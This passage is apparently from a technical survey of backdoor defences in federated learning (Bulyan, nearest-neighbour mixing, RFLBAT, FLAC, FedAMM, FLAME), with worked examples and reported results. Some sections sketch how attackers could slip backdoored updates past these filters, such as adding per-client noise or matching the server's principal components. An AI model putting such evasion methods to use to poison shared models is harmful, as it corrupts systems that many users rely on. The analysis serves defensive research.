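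In the first pass, the malicious update gets the best score, 45.9, and client 3 comes next with 50.7. Krum alone would return the malicious update, (4, 1.0), which is worse than the plain average of all seven, (4, 0.23). The next three passes pick clients 4, 3 and 2. Clients 5 and 6 tie in the last pass, and we assume the server takes client 5. The selection step has therefore removed two honest clients and kept the attacker.

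The averaging step repairs this. The selected values for the second coordinate are 0.0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 1.0, with a median of 0.2. The server averages the three values nearest the median, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, to get 0.17, dropping the attacker's 1.0 and the honest 0.0. For the first coordinate, it keeps 2, 4 and 6, which average 4. The attacker submitted the 4 among those three values, so it still contributes to the result.

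The coordinate-wise median of all seven updates would have been (4, 0.1), the same as the average of the honest updates, so the selection step did not help in this round. Selection helps against updates that are extreme as a whole, and it lets Bulyan inherit Krum's proof of convergence.

El Mhamdi and colleagues tested Bulyan on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 30 honest and 9 malicious workers, a total of $4f+3$ for $f = 9$. They report that the model converged as if only honest workers had taken part, provided the batches were large enough, but they did not test Bulyan against a backdoor.

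The requirement is demanding for federated learning. Less than a quarter of the clients in a round can be malicious, while many other rules allow almost half, so Bulyan tolerates only one attacker in a round of ten. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (Lachnit and Karame, 2025) uses a common experimental setting in which 10 of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks ten per round. About 26% of such rounds will contain two or more attackers, and Bulyan's guarantee doesn't cover them.

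### Nearest-neighbour mixing

*Fixing by Mixing*, by Allouah and colleagues, addresses a different weakness. When honest updates differ a lot, a rule that picks a single update or a middle value can give a result far from their average, even if no client has sent an extreme update.

Suppose ten honest clients send one number each, five sending $-1$ and five $+1$. The honest average is 0. If one malicious client also sends $+1$, there are six $+1$s and five $-1$s, so the median becomes 1. Krum and the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates) also give 1. Adding more honest clients doesn't help if they split evenly.

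Nearest-neighbour mixing, or NNM, replaces every update $x_i$ with the average of the $n-f$ updates nearest to it, itself included:

$$y_i = \frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{j=1}^{n-f} x_{i:j},$$

where $x_{i:j}$ is the $j$-th nearest to $x_i$. The server then runs an ordinary robust rule on the mixed updates $y_1, \dots, y_n$. In the example each update becomes the average of its ten nearest. A client that sent $-1$ gets five values of $-1$ and five of $+1$, which average 0. A client that sent $+1$ gets six of $+1$ and four of $-1$, which average 0.2. The median of the mixed values is 0.2, so the error has dropped from 1 to 0.2.

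Mixing excludes no client outright, but it can have much the same effect on an honest client with unusual data, such as the only user who types in Welsh. With seven clients and $f = 1$, an honest update that lies far from all the others drops out of the other six averages and makes up only a sixth of its own.

### The robustness coefficient

Allouah and colleagues measure a rule by a single number. A rule $F$ is $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for any $n$ vectors and any set $S$ of $n-f$ of them,

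$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar{x}_S\|^2 \le \frac{\kappa}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i - \bar{x}_S\|^2,$$

where $\bar{x}_S$ is the average over $S$. The right-hand side is $\kappa$ times the variance within $S$, so the coefficient $\kappa$ relates the rule's squared error to how much the honest clients disagree. The condition must hold for every possible $S$ because the server doesn't know which clients are honest.

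No rule can have a coefficient below $f/(n-2f)$, because a server that can't tell an attacker from an honest client with rare data has to accept some error. Suppose $f = 1$, six clients send 0 and one sends 1. If the six zeros are the honest updates, they have no variance, so the rule must return exactly 0. But if the client that sent 1 is honest and one of the zeros is malicious, the honest average is $1/6$ and the rule still returns 0. The squared error is then $1/36$ and the variance of the honest updates is $5/36$, so $\kappa \ge 1/5$.

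As the malicious share shrinks, this lower limit goes to zero. The trimmed mean follows it, but Krum, the median and the geometric median do not, as the tie-breaking attacker showed. Mixing fixes that. If $F$ is $(f,\kappa)$-robust, then mixing followed by $F$ is $(f,\kappa')$-robust with

$$\kappa' \le \frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa+1).$$

In the proof, an honest client's $n-f$ nearest neighbours and the $n-f$ honest clients are two groups of equal size drawn from $n$ clients, so they differ in at most $f$ members. Any malicious update among the neighbours displaced an honest one at least as far from the client's own update $x_i$, which limits its effect on the mixed update $y_i$. The squared distance from $y_i$ to the honest average is therefore at most $4f/(n-f)$ times the mean squared distance from $x_i$ to the honest updates. Averaged over all honest clients, that mean squared distance is twice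 the variance of the honest updates, which gives the factor of 8. The resulting bound covers both the variance that remains among the mixed updates and any shift in their average. The rule $F$ then adds an error of at most $\kappa$ times the remaining variance, and combining that error with the shift gives the factor $\kappa+1$.

A second theorem extends this bound to training. It assumes that honest clients send exact gradients, computed on their whole datasets, and that $G^2$ bounds the variance among those gradients. After $T$ steps, the squared gradient norm of the honest clients' average loss is at most $4\kappa G^2$ plus a term that shrinks like $1/T$. Longer training doesn't reduce the first term, so non-IID data leaves a permanent error. Earlier work showed that no algorithm can get this error below the order of $(f/n)G^2$, and mixing reaches that order. The theorem doesn't cover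 clients that train for several passes before they report, as federated clients usually do, but the bound on a single aggregation holds for any vectors.

### What mixing did in experiments

The main experiment used MNIST with 17 workers, 4 of them malicious, and a very uneven split of the data (Dirichlet $\alpha = 0.1$). Allouah and colleagues ran five attacks. In three of them the attacker sends a gradient built to push training off course, in another it trains on false labels, and in the last it copies one honest worker to give that worker's data too much weight. The accuracies below are each rule's worst across the five attacks. The coefficients come from the proven formulas with $n = 17$ and $f = 4$.

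| Rule | Proven coefficient alone | With mixing | Worst accuracy alone | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 8.7 | 23.8 | 10.2% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 8.3 | 23.0 | 57.9% | 75.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 8.3 | 23.0 | 19.5% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 3.9 | 11.9 | 27.5% | 79.0% |

Without an attack, plain averaging reached 98% accuracy. Mixing raised the worst-case accuracy of every rule, and took Krum's from random guessing to a usable level. But under one of the attacks, the geometric median scored 92% alone and 81% with mixing. All of these figures are the best accuracy at any point in 800 training steps, so they overstate a rule's performance if the model got worse later.

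Bucketing, an older method that averages randomly chosen groups of updates before aggregation, had worst cases between 36% and 43%. It reduces variance only on average across random draws. In an unlucky draw, every malicious update lands in a different group, so the share of groups containing a malicious update is higher than the original share of malicious updates.

In the table, mixing worsens the proven coefficients but improves the accuracies. The theorem concerns orders of magnitude, and the factor of 8 outweighs the gain unless attackers are rare. For Krum, the proven coefficient improves only if fewer than about 10% of clients are malicious. With one attacker among 100 it falls from 6.1 to 0.57, but with 4 among 17 the theorem can't explain the improvement in accuracy. Allouah and colleagues make a similar point about the trimmed mean, which already has a coefficient of the best possible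 order and still gained 50 points. They suspect that an average-case analysis would explain gains that their worst-case analysis misses.

### Later refinements

All of this assumes that the server knows $f$. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) examines the case where it has only an estimate $\hat f$. If the estimate is right, Krum after mixing has a coefficient of at most $56f/(n-2f)$, which matches the lower limit up to a constant factor. If the estimate is too high, the best achievable order is $\hat f/(n-f-\hat f)$. With one real attacker among 100 clients, an estimate of 20 raises that figure from about 0.01 to 0.25. An estimate that is too low is worse, because each mixed update then averages $n-\hat f$ vectors when only $n-f$ are honest, so every average must contain malicious vectors, however far they are from the honest ones.

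Other recent papers adjust the theory around mixing. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) treats mixing as one of a family of methods in which the server simulates a round of robust averaging between neighbours in a decentralised network, and uses this to design steps with tighter bounds. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026) gives upper bounds for Multi-Krum, which the 2023 analysis left out, and a new lower bound for Krum. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) studies the limits of training with any rule that has such a coefficient. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (2026) proves a version for a definition without the squares, but needs an extra assumption about the honest cluster to include mixing. I expect such an assumption to be hardest to meet with non-IID data.

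### Close to the honest average, and still backdoored

These results bound a distance, or the progress of training on honest data. A backdoor can fit inside both bounds.

In the model with 10 million weights, the variance of the honest updates is about 500. With 100 clients, one attacker, and mixing followed by Krum, the guarantee allows the result to lie up to $\sqrt{0.57 \times 500} \approx 16.9$ from the honest average. An attacker who shifts the 50,000 weights of one layer by 0.02 each makes a change of length 4.5, so the whole change could enter the global model in one round without violating the guarantee. Even the smallest possible coefficient, $1/98$, would allow an error of 2.3, about half the change, and a multi-shot attacker can try again in later rounds. The proof doesn't exclude errors this large, though the rule may let through less.

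The training theorem has the same gap as Krum's convergence proof because it concerns only the loss on honest clients' data, which contains no triggered inputs. A proof that excludes a backdoor would have to show that no model within the permitted distance gives the attacker's answer on triggered inputs, but none of these theorems covers the model's outputs on such inputs.

*Defending the Edge* (Obioma, Sun and Mustafa, 2025) makes the practical version of this argument, that rules such as Multi-Krum and Bulyan have guarantees against attackers who want to degrade the model but struggle when an attacker scales its updates to a normal size and keeps the backdoor. The paper gives this as a reason to prefer its own defence. It bases the argument on how the rules work and doesn't prove that they must fail.

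Lachnit and Karame think the usual tests make Bulyan look weaker than it is. They reviewed 15 attack papers and found that researchers carefully tune the malicious clients' training settings but choose the honest clients' settings more or less by habit. In the published experiments for A3FL, the attack that optimises a small patch, the honest learning rate drops sharply just as the attack begins, so honest clients can do little to undo the backdoor. When Lachnit and Karame kept that rate constant at 0.02, the backdoor's lifespan fell by up to 79%, though main-task accuracy also fell by up to 9.7%. In further tests with plain averaging, raising the honest clients' initial learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5 lowered the peak success rates of four attacks by 4 to 52 percentage points.

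In these tests, a higher learning rate weakened backdoors, even though it makes honest updates longer and probably spreads them further apart, which would loosen the bound on a robust rule's error. The distance that the theorems bound therefore seems to be a poor guide to whether a backdoor survives. Survival depends at least as much on how strongly honest training counteracts the backdoor.

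## Dimensionality reduction, then clustering: RFLBAT and its successors

A backdoor confined to one layer barely changes the distance between two updates, so Krum and similar distance-based rules have little evidence of it. In RFLBAT, the server instead projects the updates onto a plane, clusters them there and trusts one of the clusters. Two later designs, FLAC and FedAMM, form the clusters differently, and FedAMM also changes how the server decides which cluster to trust.

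### Distances between updates with millions of weights

In the earlier example of a model with 10 million weights, a malicious change to one layer raised the distance between two updates by only 1%. Honest clients differ in how much data they have and how unusual it is, and if one moves the model 10% farther than another, that difference hides the attacker's 1%. The 1% would be easy to spot if every client's weights varied independently and by the same amount, because a sum over 10 million small differences hardly fluctuates, so honest distances would agree to within about 0.1%.

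Angles between whole models are also small because the models share a starting point. For example, the two-weight models (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine distance of 0.0002. PCA first subtracts their mean, (100, 0), which leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1). These point in opposite directions and have a cosine distance of 2.

*FedAMM* (Gai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured cosine distances for ten client models before and after PCA. For a small network trained on MNIST, the distances ranged from 0 to 0.10 before PCA and from 0 to 1.0 after it. For a larger network on CIFAR-10, the top of the range rose from 0.08 to 1.2. Much of this increase probably comes from removing the models' shared starting point, which the server could also do by comparing updates instead of models. A wider range also doesn't show that the malicious models are the ones that stand out.

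### What two principal components keep and lose

PCA helps mainly because it can pick out a change that several clients share. In the 10-million-weight example, the total variance of the honest updates is about 500. If the honest differences are random, 100 clients spread this variance almost evenly over 99 directions, with about 5 in each. If 20 of the clients then shift the same 50,000 weights by 0.02, their common shift has length 4.5 and adds a variance of $0.2 \times 0.8 \times 4.5^2 \approx 3.2$ along a single direction. The variance in that direction rises to about 8, which makes it the first principal component, and the 20 attackers separate from the rest even though the distances barely change.

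With non-IID data, the differences between honest clients' updates aren't spread so evenly. A few large ones, such as those caused by the language people type in, can account for both principal components. Suppose eight honest clients send (6, 0, 0), (−6, 0, 0), (0, 4, 0), (0, −4, 0), (3, 2, 0), (3, −2, 0), (−3, 2, 0) and (−3, −2, 0), and two malicious clients send (1, 0, 2) and (−1, 0, 2). The backdoor is the 2 in the third coordinate. The principal components are the coordinates, in order of variance.

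| Coordinate | Honest values | Malicious values | Variance | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −6 to 6 | −1 and 1 | 11.0 | yes |
| Second | −4 to 4 | 0 and 0 | 4.8 | yes |
| Third | all 0 | 2 and 2 | 0.64 | no |

The server's projection keeps 96% of the variance but discards the third coordinate, which separates the attackers perfectly and is the only one that distinguishes them. After projection, the attackers are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), closer to the centre than any honest client.

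If a fraction $p$ of clients share a shift of length $a$, the shift adds a variance of $p(1-p)a^2$. To exceed the second coordinate's variance of 4.8, the two attackers here would need a shift of about 5.5 instead of 2, and a lone attacker among 100 clients would need about 22. PCA is therefore much better at exposing a large group of colluding clients than a single careful one.

*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) makes a related criticism of RoPE, an earlier PCA-based defence, pointing out that its success depends on the strength of the backdoor and the distribution of the data, and that it can exclude honest models. The paper instead proposes projection pursuit, a family of methods that look for directions with unusual structure, such as two separate groups, rather than directions with the most variance. In the example, such a search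 could find the third coordinate. PCA also ignores labels. *FL-PBM* (2026) counts this as an advantage when it applies PCA to clients' training data, because the labels there may be false.

### RFLBAT

Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *RFLBAT*, noticed that malicious and honest updates which looked mixed together in the full space formed separate groups on the first two principal components. Their defence has five steps:

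1. The server projects each update onto two components, giving a point $z_i$.
2. It adds up each point's distances to all the others, $\Gamma_i = \sum_{j \ne i} \|z_i - z_j\|$, and excludes any client whose total is more than 10 times the median.
3. It groups the remaining points with K-means.
4. It selects the cluster whose members are least alike.
5. It repeats the outlier test inside that cluster with a stricter threshold of 4, then averages the full updates of the clients that remain.

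The early outlier test protects K-means, because one extreme point can pull a centre towards itself or take up a cluster of its own. The later test is meant to remove attackers who ended up in the selected cluster.

For the selection in step 4, the server goes back to the full updates. It computes each client's average cosine similarity to the other members of its cluster, takes the median of these averages, and selects

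$$c^* = \arg\min_c\ \operatorname*{median}_{j \in c}\ \frac{1}{|c|-1}\sum_{i \in c,\ i \ne j} \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_j).$$

If the members of one cluster have a typical similarity of 0.8 and those of another 0.3, the server trusts the second, regardless of its size. This replaces the honest-majority assumption with FoolsGold's assumption that attackers resemble each other. *STAR-FL* (2026) uses much the same method, but only on the updates to the model's last layer. It also compares similarity within the clusters, because the smaller cluster is not necessarily malicious.

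Wang and colleagues tested RFLBAT on MNIST, handwritten characters from 3,500 writers (FEMNIST) and Amazon food reviews, with 10%, 50% and 90% of clients malicious. The models ranged from 7,850 to about 6 million weights, so the smallest is a weak test of the argument about high dimensions. The image trigger was a fixed group of pixels, and the text trigger was a sentence about wanting noodles. Malicious clients used the same training settings as honest ones, differed only in their data, and did not try to evade the defence.

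With 90% malicious clients and IID data on MNIST, RFLBAT held the attack success rate to about 0.5%, while the rate reached nearly 100% under FoolsGold, Multi-Krum and two versions of the geometric median. With 10% malicious clients and non-IID data, Multi-Krum also stopped the attack on MNIST, but the success rate was 27.5% under FoolsGold and about 70% under the two geometric medians. On FEMNIST, the attack success rate under Multi-Krum was near 99% even with 10% malicious clients. RFLBAT stopped the attack there and reduced main-task accuracy by less than three percentage points.

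In another test, 40 of 100 clients carried out a distributed attack in four groups, each training on a quarter of the trigger. Attackers either sent their updates unchanged or multiplied them by 100.

| Dataset | Attack success, unchanged | Attack success, × 100 | Main-task accuracy, unchanged | Main-task accuracy, × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.8% | 0.7% | 89.1% | 90.2% |
| FEMNIST | 4.1% | 2.4% | 66.1% | 68.6% |
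| Amazon | 5.1% | 3.2% | 41.8% | 43.3% |

Scaling the malicious updates weakened the attack because it made the attackers easier to separate from honest clients. In Wang and colleagues' plot for MNIST, a few attackers lay among the scattered honest clients when the updates were not scaled, so the selected cluster excluded some honest clients and included some attackers. After scaling, the two groups lay far apart.

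Wang and colleagues didn't test RFLBAT with individual steps removed, so we can't tell how much the two outlier tests add. The early one probably did little against the scaled attack. If 60 honest points lie close together and 40 malicious ones are a distance $D$ away, each malicious point's total distance to the others is at least about $60D$, and each honest point's is about $40D$. The ratio is 1.5, or somewhat more if the four groups of attackers lie apart, but still far below 10. K-means and the similarity rule must have removed most of these attackers.

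The selection rule can also discard updates from honest clients when the data is very uneven, because those updates may form several clusters and the server keeps only one. RFLBAT did worst at the most uneven split tested, Dirichlet $\alpha = 0.1$, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to the discarded updates. Honest updates could also be lost in rounds with no attacker, because the server still has to select a single cluster.

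### FLAC: coarse and fine clustering

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Granularity Clustering Approach for Federated Backdoor Defense with the Adam Optimizer*, drop the projection. Their defence, FLAC, keeps all the weights but gives more importance to the output layer, typically multiplying its weights by 1.5, since a backdoor has to change the classification. It then adds two cosine distances:

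$$H_{ij} = \lambda\,(1-\cos(w'_i, w'_j)) + (1-\lambda)(1-\cos(v_i, v_j)).$$

Here $w'_i$ is client $i$'s weighted model, $v_i$ is the change in its model over three rounds, and $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. The $v_i$ term requires clients that take part repeatedly.

For the coarse clustering, the server builds a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all clients with the smallest total distance. Cutting the longest link leaves two groups, and the server flags the tighter one, again assuming that attackers resemble each other. The fine clustering uses DBSCAN, which groups points in dense regions by joining those within a set distance of each other. If DBSCAN puts all clients in one cluster, the server flags none of them. Otherwise it flags the cluster with the most internal variation. The server excludes clients that either method flagged, clips the remaining models and averages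 them.

One method flags a tight group and the other a loose one, which could help them catch different attackers. Yuan and colleagues counted the malicious submissions each method caught over a whole training run on a dataset of electricity use by household devices. The tree caught 170 and DBSCAN caught 165. Both methods caught 122 of the same submissions, so together they caught 213.

These counts allow a rare check on the independence assumption. Yuan and colleagues report that FLAC rejected more than 90% of attackers. If that holds for this dataset, there were between 213 and 237 malicious submissions, and two independent filters with these catch rates would both catch between 118 and 132 of them. The actual overlap was 122, so although each method missed 20% to 30% of the attackers, their misses seem to have been close to independent. The counts leave out honest clients that either method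 excluded, and the attackers weren't trying to evade both methods.

FLAC also has an ablation, which gives the average main-task accuracy on eight time-series datasets under attack.

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full FLAC | 63.2% |
| Without clipping | 61.5% |
| Without the update direction | 58.5% |
| Without extra weight on the output layer | 57.8% |
| Without DBSCAN | 50.3% |
| Ordinary gradient descent instead of Adam | 46.7% |
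| Without the spanning tree | 40.4% |

Both clustering steps contribute a lot, while clipping adds little and sometimes hurts. Removing clipping raised accuracy on heartbeat recordings from 88.0% to 92.4%. The effect of Adam, a training method that adapts the step size for each weight, is harder to interpret because Adam may simply train a better model.

But Yuan and colleagues report only accuracy, not attack success rate. Their attacks lowered accuracy considerably, so the results show that FLAC limits damage to the main task, though they can't show whether a backdoor survived.

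FLAC also reintroduces the assumption that most clients are honest. If the two methods flag more than half of the clients, the server ignores the clustering, because Yuan and colleagues consider so many attackers unrealistic. So if 60 of 100 clients are malicious and the tree correctly flags all 60, the server still passes them on to the clipping step.

### FedAMM: when most clients are malicious

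A malicious majority is possible if an attacker can register many fake clients. *MUDGUARD* (2025) notes that two earlier defences, FLTrust and Zeno++, handle this case by giving the server its own dataset to check updates against. FedAMM does not use such a dataset.

For each client, the server measures a weight's importance as the absolute value of the weight multiplied by its change in the current round. It then lists the $k$ most and $k$ least important weights and compares these lists with those of other clients and of the global model. The comparison combines the ranking of the shared weights with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of shared weights divided by the number that appear on at least one of the lists. Two lists of 100 weights with 60 in common have a Jaccard similarity of $60/140$, or 0.43. A client whose lists closely match the others gets a high score, which the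 server treats as a sign of malice.

The server then projects the models with PCA and groups them by cosine distance using OPTICS, a density-based method that can find clusters of different densities. The server trusts the cluster with the lowest total score, clips its updates to their median length, averages them and adds noise to the layers that changed least.

FedAMM replaces an assumption about how many clients are malicious with an assumption that malicious clients agree with each other more than honest clients do about which weights matter. FEDCPA, an earlier filter that uses the same kind of lists, assumes the opposite. Gai and colleagues say the pattern reverses once attackers are in the majority. However, their formula keeps the same sign whatever the share of malicious clients, and it adds the scores in a cluster instead of averaging them, which favours small clusters. With 8 honest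 clients scoring 0.5 each and 3 malicious ones scoring 0.9 each, the totals are 4.0 and 2.7, and the server would trust the attackers because their total is lower. The reported results don't show this failure, even with only 20% malicious clients.

Gai and colleagues used 100 clients, selected 40 per round and tested one kind of backdoor, a fixed patch of pixels. The attackers did not know the defence. The table compares attack success rates with those under FLAME, which keeps the largest cluster.

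| Malicious share | FedAMM, MNIST | FedAMM, clothing images | FedAMM, CIFAR-10 | FLAME, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.14% | 0.19% | 4.82% | 5.35% |
| 40% | 0.16% | 0.18% | 3.94% | 21.98% |
| 60% | 0.16% | 0.29% | 5.67% | 97.43% |
| 80% | 1.14% | 0.28% | 5.53% | 97.57% |
| 90% | 3.01% | 5.31% | 5.11% | 97.95% |

At 80%, FedAMM's main-task accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 72.2%, compared with 76.6% for plain averaging. Part of that loss may come from excluding honest clients. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, only about 82% of the models FedAMM excluded were malicious. If 24 of the 40 clients in a round were malicious and FedAMM excluded them all, it would also have excluded about 5 of the 16 honest ones.

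Gai and colleagues compared alternatives for only one component of FedAMM, the clustering method. With 60% malicious clients, DBSCAN discarded many honest models as outliers and HDBSCAN split them among several clusters, while OPTICS kept most of them together. They didn't remove the scores, the clipping or the noise to see what each contributes. FoolsGold is a rough comparison, since it also treats similarity between clients as a sign of an attack but has no clustering. The attack success rate against it on MNIST was already 99.9% with 40% malicious clients, so the similarity assumption alone can't explain FedAMM's results.

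No result of this kind can be a general guarantee, because the lower limit on the robustness coefficient, $f/(n-2f)$, grows without bound as the malicious share approaches half. FedAMM works past that point only if the attackers' models are similar enough to one another to be detected. Gai and colleagues found that when attackers sent random noise to ruin the model, FEDCPA kept higher accuracy than FedAMM on MNIST and the clothing images with 20% or 40% malicious clients. They explain that noisy models have little in common, so FedAMM's scores fail.

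### When malicious and honest clients overlap

RFLBAT works only if malicious clients are separated from honest ones after the projection. Obioma and colleagues plotted clients on two principal components and found the malicious ones among the honest ones, which would leave K-means with no useful boundary. However, they did not run RFLBAT, and they projected changes in the models' internal representations (the activations of an inner layer on a small set of test inputs), whereas RFLBAT projects changes in the weights. Their result therefore doesn't directly contradict Wang and colleagues' plots, but it does show that backdoored clients aren't always separable in two dimensions.

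The same paper partly supports the similarity assumption. In a test with ten clients, three of them malicious, the malicious models were more alike than the honest ones. But one attack, Anticipate, is designed to vary its updates. With a filter for low variation and high similarity, the attack's success rate was still 95.5%. Adding a check for inflated updates reduced it to 1.8%.

An attacker who knows the defence can also target the projection. Fenaux and colleagues argue that an attacker who sees the honest updates can compute the same principal components as the server, then train its own updates to land in the trusted cluster while still differing enough from one another.

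Even without seeing the honest updates, attackers could try to make their own updates look different from each other. Suppose 20 malicious clients share a backdoor update of length 1, and each adds its own random noise of length 2. The cosine similarity between any two of them drops from 1 to about 0.2, and if honest clients have a typical similarity of 0.3, RFLBAT's rule would select the malicious cluster. The noise would probably hardly show on two principal components, because it points in a different direction for each client. When the server averages the 20 updates, the noise shrinks to a length of about 0.45 while the backdoor keeps its full length. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Gai and colleagues tested this disguise.

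## Clustering, clipping and noise: FLAME

RFLBAT and its successors have no defence against malicious updates that lie among the honest ones. FLAME is designed on the assumption that filtering will miss some of these. Its filter is meant to remove only updates with an unusual direction. The server then clips the remaining updates and adds noise to their average, to weaken any backdoor that got through. Nguyen and colleagues presented the design at the USENIX Security conference in 2022. They supported the combination with a theorem about how much noise is enough and, more convincingly, with tests that add the layers one at a time.

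### The algorithm

In round $t$ the server sends out the global model $G_{t-1}$ and gets back local models $W_1, \dots, W_n$. It then takes six steps.

1. It computes the cosine distance $c_{ij}$ between every pair of models.
2. It runs HDBSCAN on these distances with a minimum cluster size of $n/2 + 1$, keeps the $L$ models in the resulting cluster and excludes all others as outliers.
3. It measures the length of every client's update, $e_i = \|W_i - G_{t-1}\|$, and takes the median, $S_t$. The excluded clients count here too.
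4. It clips each kept update to that median:

$$W_i^c = G_{t-1} + (W_i - G_{t-1})\cdot\min(1,\ S_t/e_i).$$

5. It averages the $L$ clipped models with equal weights.
6. It adds an independent draw from $N(0,\sigma^2)$ to every weight of the average, where

$$\sigma = \lambda S_t, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}}.$$

The parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ come from differential privacy, and the server's operator chooses them.

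FLAME's minimum cluster size protects its filter against decoys. If the server used K-means with two clusters, an attacker could have some clients send random models and others send backdoored ones. The random models would differ so much from the rest that they would take up one cluster, and the backdoored models would end up with the honest ones in the other. A cluster in FLAME must contain more than half of the clients, so there can be only one, and decoys and backdoored models can both be outliers. HDBSCAN links the closest models first, then picks the group with the most even density among those that are large enough. That group may contain only slightly more than half of the clients, so the filter can exclude many honest clients even when nobody attacks.

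Taking the median over all clients keeps the clipping bound independent of the filter's mistakes. If most clients are honest, the median update length lies within the range of honest lengths, even if the filter has excluded honest clients and kept malicious ones.

FLAME describes the distances in step 1 as cosine distances between updates, but its pseudocode compares whole models. Scaling an update doesn't change its cosine distance from other updates, as the paper intends, but it does change the distance between the resulting models. For example, if the global model is (100, 0), the updates (0, 1) and (0, 3) point the same way, but the models they produce are about as far apart in cosine distance as those produced by the opposite updates (0, 1) and (0, −1).

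The filter is meant to remove models with an unusual direction, clipping is meant to limit updates that an attacker scaled up, and noise is meant to counter updates that hardly differ from honest ones. No layer specifically targets attacks that change only a small part of the network.

### A round with eight clients

In this invented round, the global model is (0, 0), so each local model equals its update. The second coordinate carries the backdoor. There are three attackers, one of each kind, and a cluster needs at least five members.

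| Client | Update | Length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, honest | (0.9, −0.1) | 0.91 | kept |
| 2, honest | (1.0, −0.1) | 1.00 | kept |
| 3, honest | (1.2, −0.1) | 1.20 | kept and clipped |
| 4, honest | (1.0, 0.1) | 1.00 | kept |
| 5, honest | (1.1, 0.1) | 1.10 | kept and clipped |
| 6, unusual direction | (0.2, 1.0) | 1.02 | excluded |
| 7, scaled up | (10.0, 1.2) | 10.07 | kept and clipped |
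| 8, nearly honest | (1.0, 0.2) | 1.02 | kept |

Clients 1 to 3 form one tight group and clients 4, 5, 7 and 8 form another. Neither group has the five members HDBSCAN requires, so it joins them into a cluster of seven, all within a cosine distance of 0.05 of each other. Client 6 is at least 0.62 from every other client and becomes an outlier. The median update length is 1.02, and clipping shrinks client 7's update to that length, giving (1.01, 0.12).

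| Updates averaged | Result |
|---|---|
| All eight | (2.05, 0.29) |
| The seven kept | (2.31, 0.19) |
| The seven kept, clipped | (0.99, 0.03) |
| Honest clients only | (1.04, −0.02) |

The filter removes part of the backdoor but also makes the first coordinate worse, because client 7 now has a larger share of the average. Clipping repairs most of the damage but leaves a shift of about 0.05 in the second coordinate, mainly from clients 7 and 8.

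With $\lambda = 0.01$ the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.01, too little to hide that shift. In a real network the server adds noise to every weight, so the noise vector as a whole is much longer. Nguyen and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.01$ for a network with about 507,000 weights, which gives a noise vector about $0.01 \times \sqrt{507{,}000} \approx 7.1$ times as long as $S_t$. For their CIFAR-10 and text models they used $\lambda = 0.001$, and the noise is about 1.6 and 4.5 times $S_t$. In all three cases the noise is longer than any clipped update.

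But this noise points in a random direction, so its component along any one direction, including the backdoor's, typically has a size of only $\lambda S_t$. It therefore can't reliably cancel the backdoor by subtraction. It would have to disturb the network enough to stop the trigger from working while preserving performance on the main task, and whether that happens depends on the network.

### Adding the layers one at a time

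Nguyen and colleagues tested the layers on traffic from household devices such as cameras and smart plugs. The model learns to detect unusual traffic, and the backdoor makes it treat traffic from devices infected with the Mirai malware as normal. Of the 100 clients in each round, 40 were malicious. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the main-task accuracy.

| Noise $\sigma$ | Noise only | Filter and noise | Filter, clipping and noise |
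|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 80.5% | 0% / 100% |
| 0.08 | 3.5% / 66.7% | 0% / 66.7% | 0% / 100% |
| 0.10 | 0% / 54.2% | 0% / 66.1% | 0% / 87.6% |

Noise alone removed the backdoor completely only at $\sigma = 0.10$, where the model got little more than half of ordinary inputs right. When the filter ran first, $\sigma = 0.01$ was enough, though accuracy still fell to 80.5%. Adding clipping restored accuracy to 100%.

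The table is less informative about what each layer does. It has no row without noise, so the filter may have removed this backdoor on its own. In two other experiments on the same data, the filter kept only benign models. It is also unclear why clipping should restore accuracy, because $\sigma$ was the same in each row. Noise of 0.01 on its own did not reduce accuracy, so the drop to 80.5% must involve the filter. There is also no test of clipping and noise without the filter, so we don't know whether those two layers would be enough.

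An appendix gives the filter's precision, which Nguyen and colleagues call a true positive rate, against the constrain-and-scale attack.

| Dataset | Excluded models that were malicious | Kept models that were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 22.2% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 86.2% |
| Device traffic | 59.5% | 100% |

On Reddit posts and CIFAR-10, more than three-quarters of the excluded models were honest. The filter seems to discard a large share of the models in a round, however many attackers there are. In a device-traffic test with 40 malicious clients out of 100, it kept only honest models and 95.2% of its exclusions were correct, so it excluded 42 models, two of them honest. The 59.5% in the table may come from a round with 25 malicious clients out of 100, as in another of the paper's tests on this data. If so, the filter again excluded 42 models, 17 of them honest.

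These false exclusions lowered average accuracy only slightly. In attack-free training runs on six types of device, the model needed 1.67 extra rounds on average, and four at most, to reach 99% of its accuracy without the defence. Average accuracy can't show whether FLAME excluded the same unusual clients every time.

The CIFAR-10 results are the best evidence for the later layers, clipping and noise. About 14% of the models that passed clustering were malicious, yet the attack success rate was 0%. Clipping, noise or both must have neutralised them, unless that many malicious models were too weak to plant the backdoor anyway.

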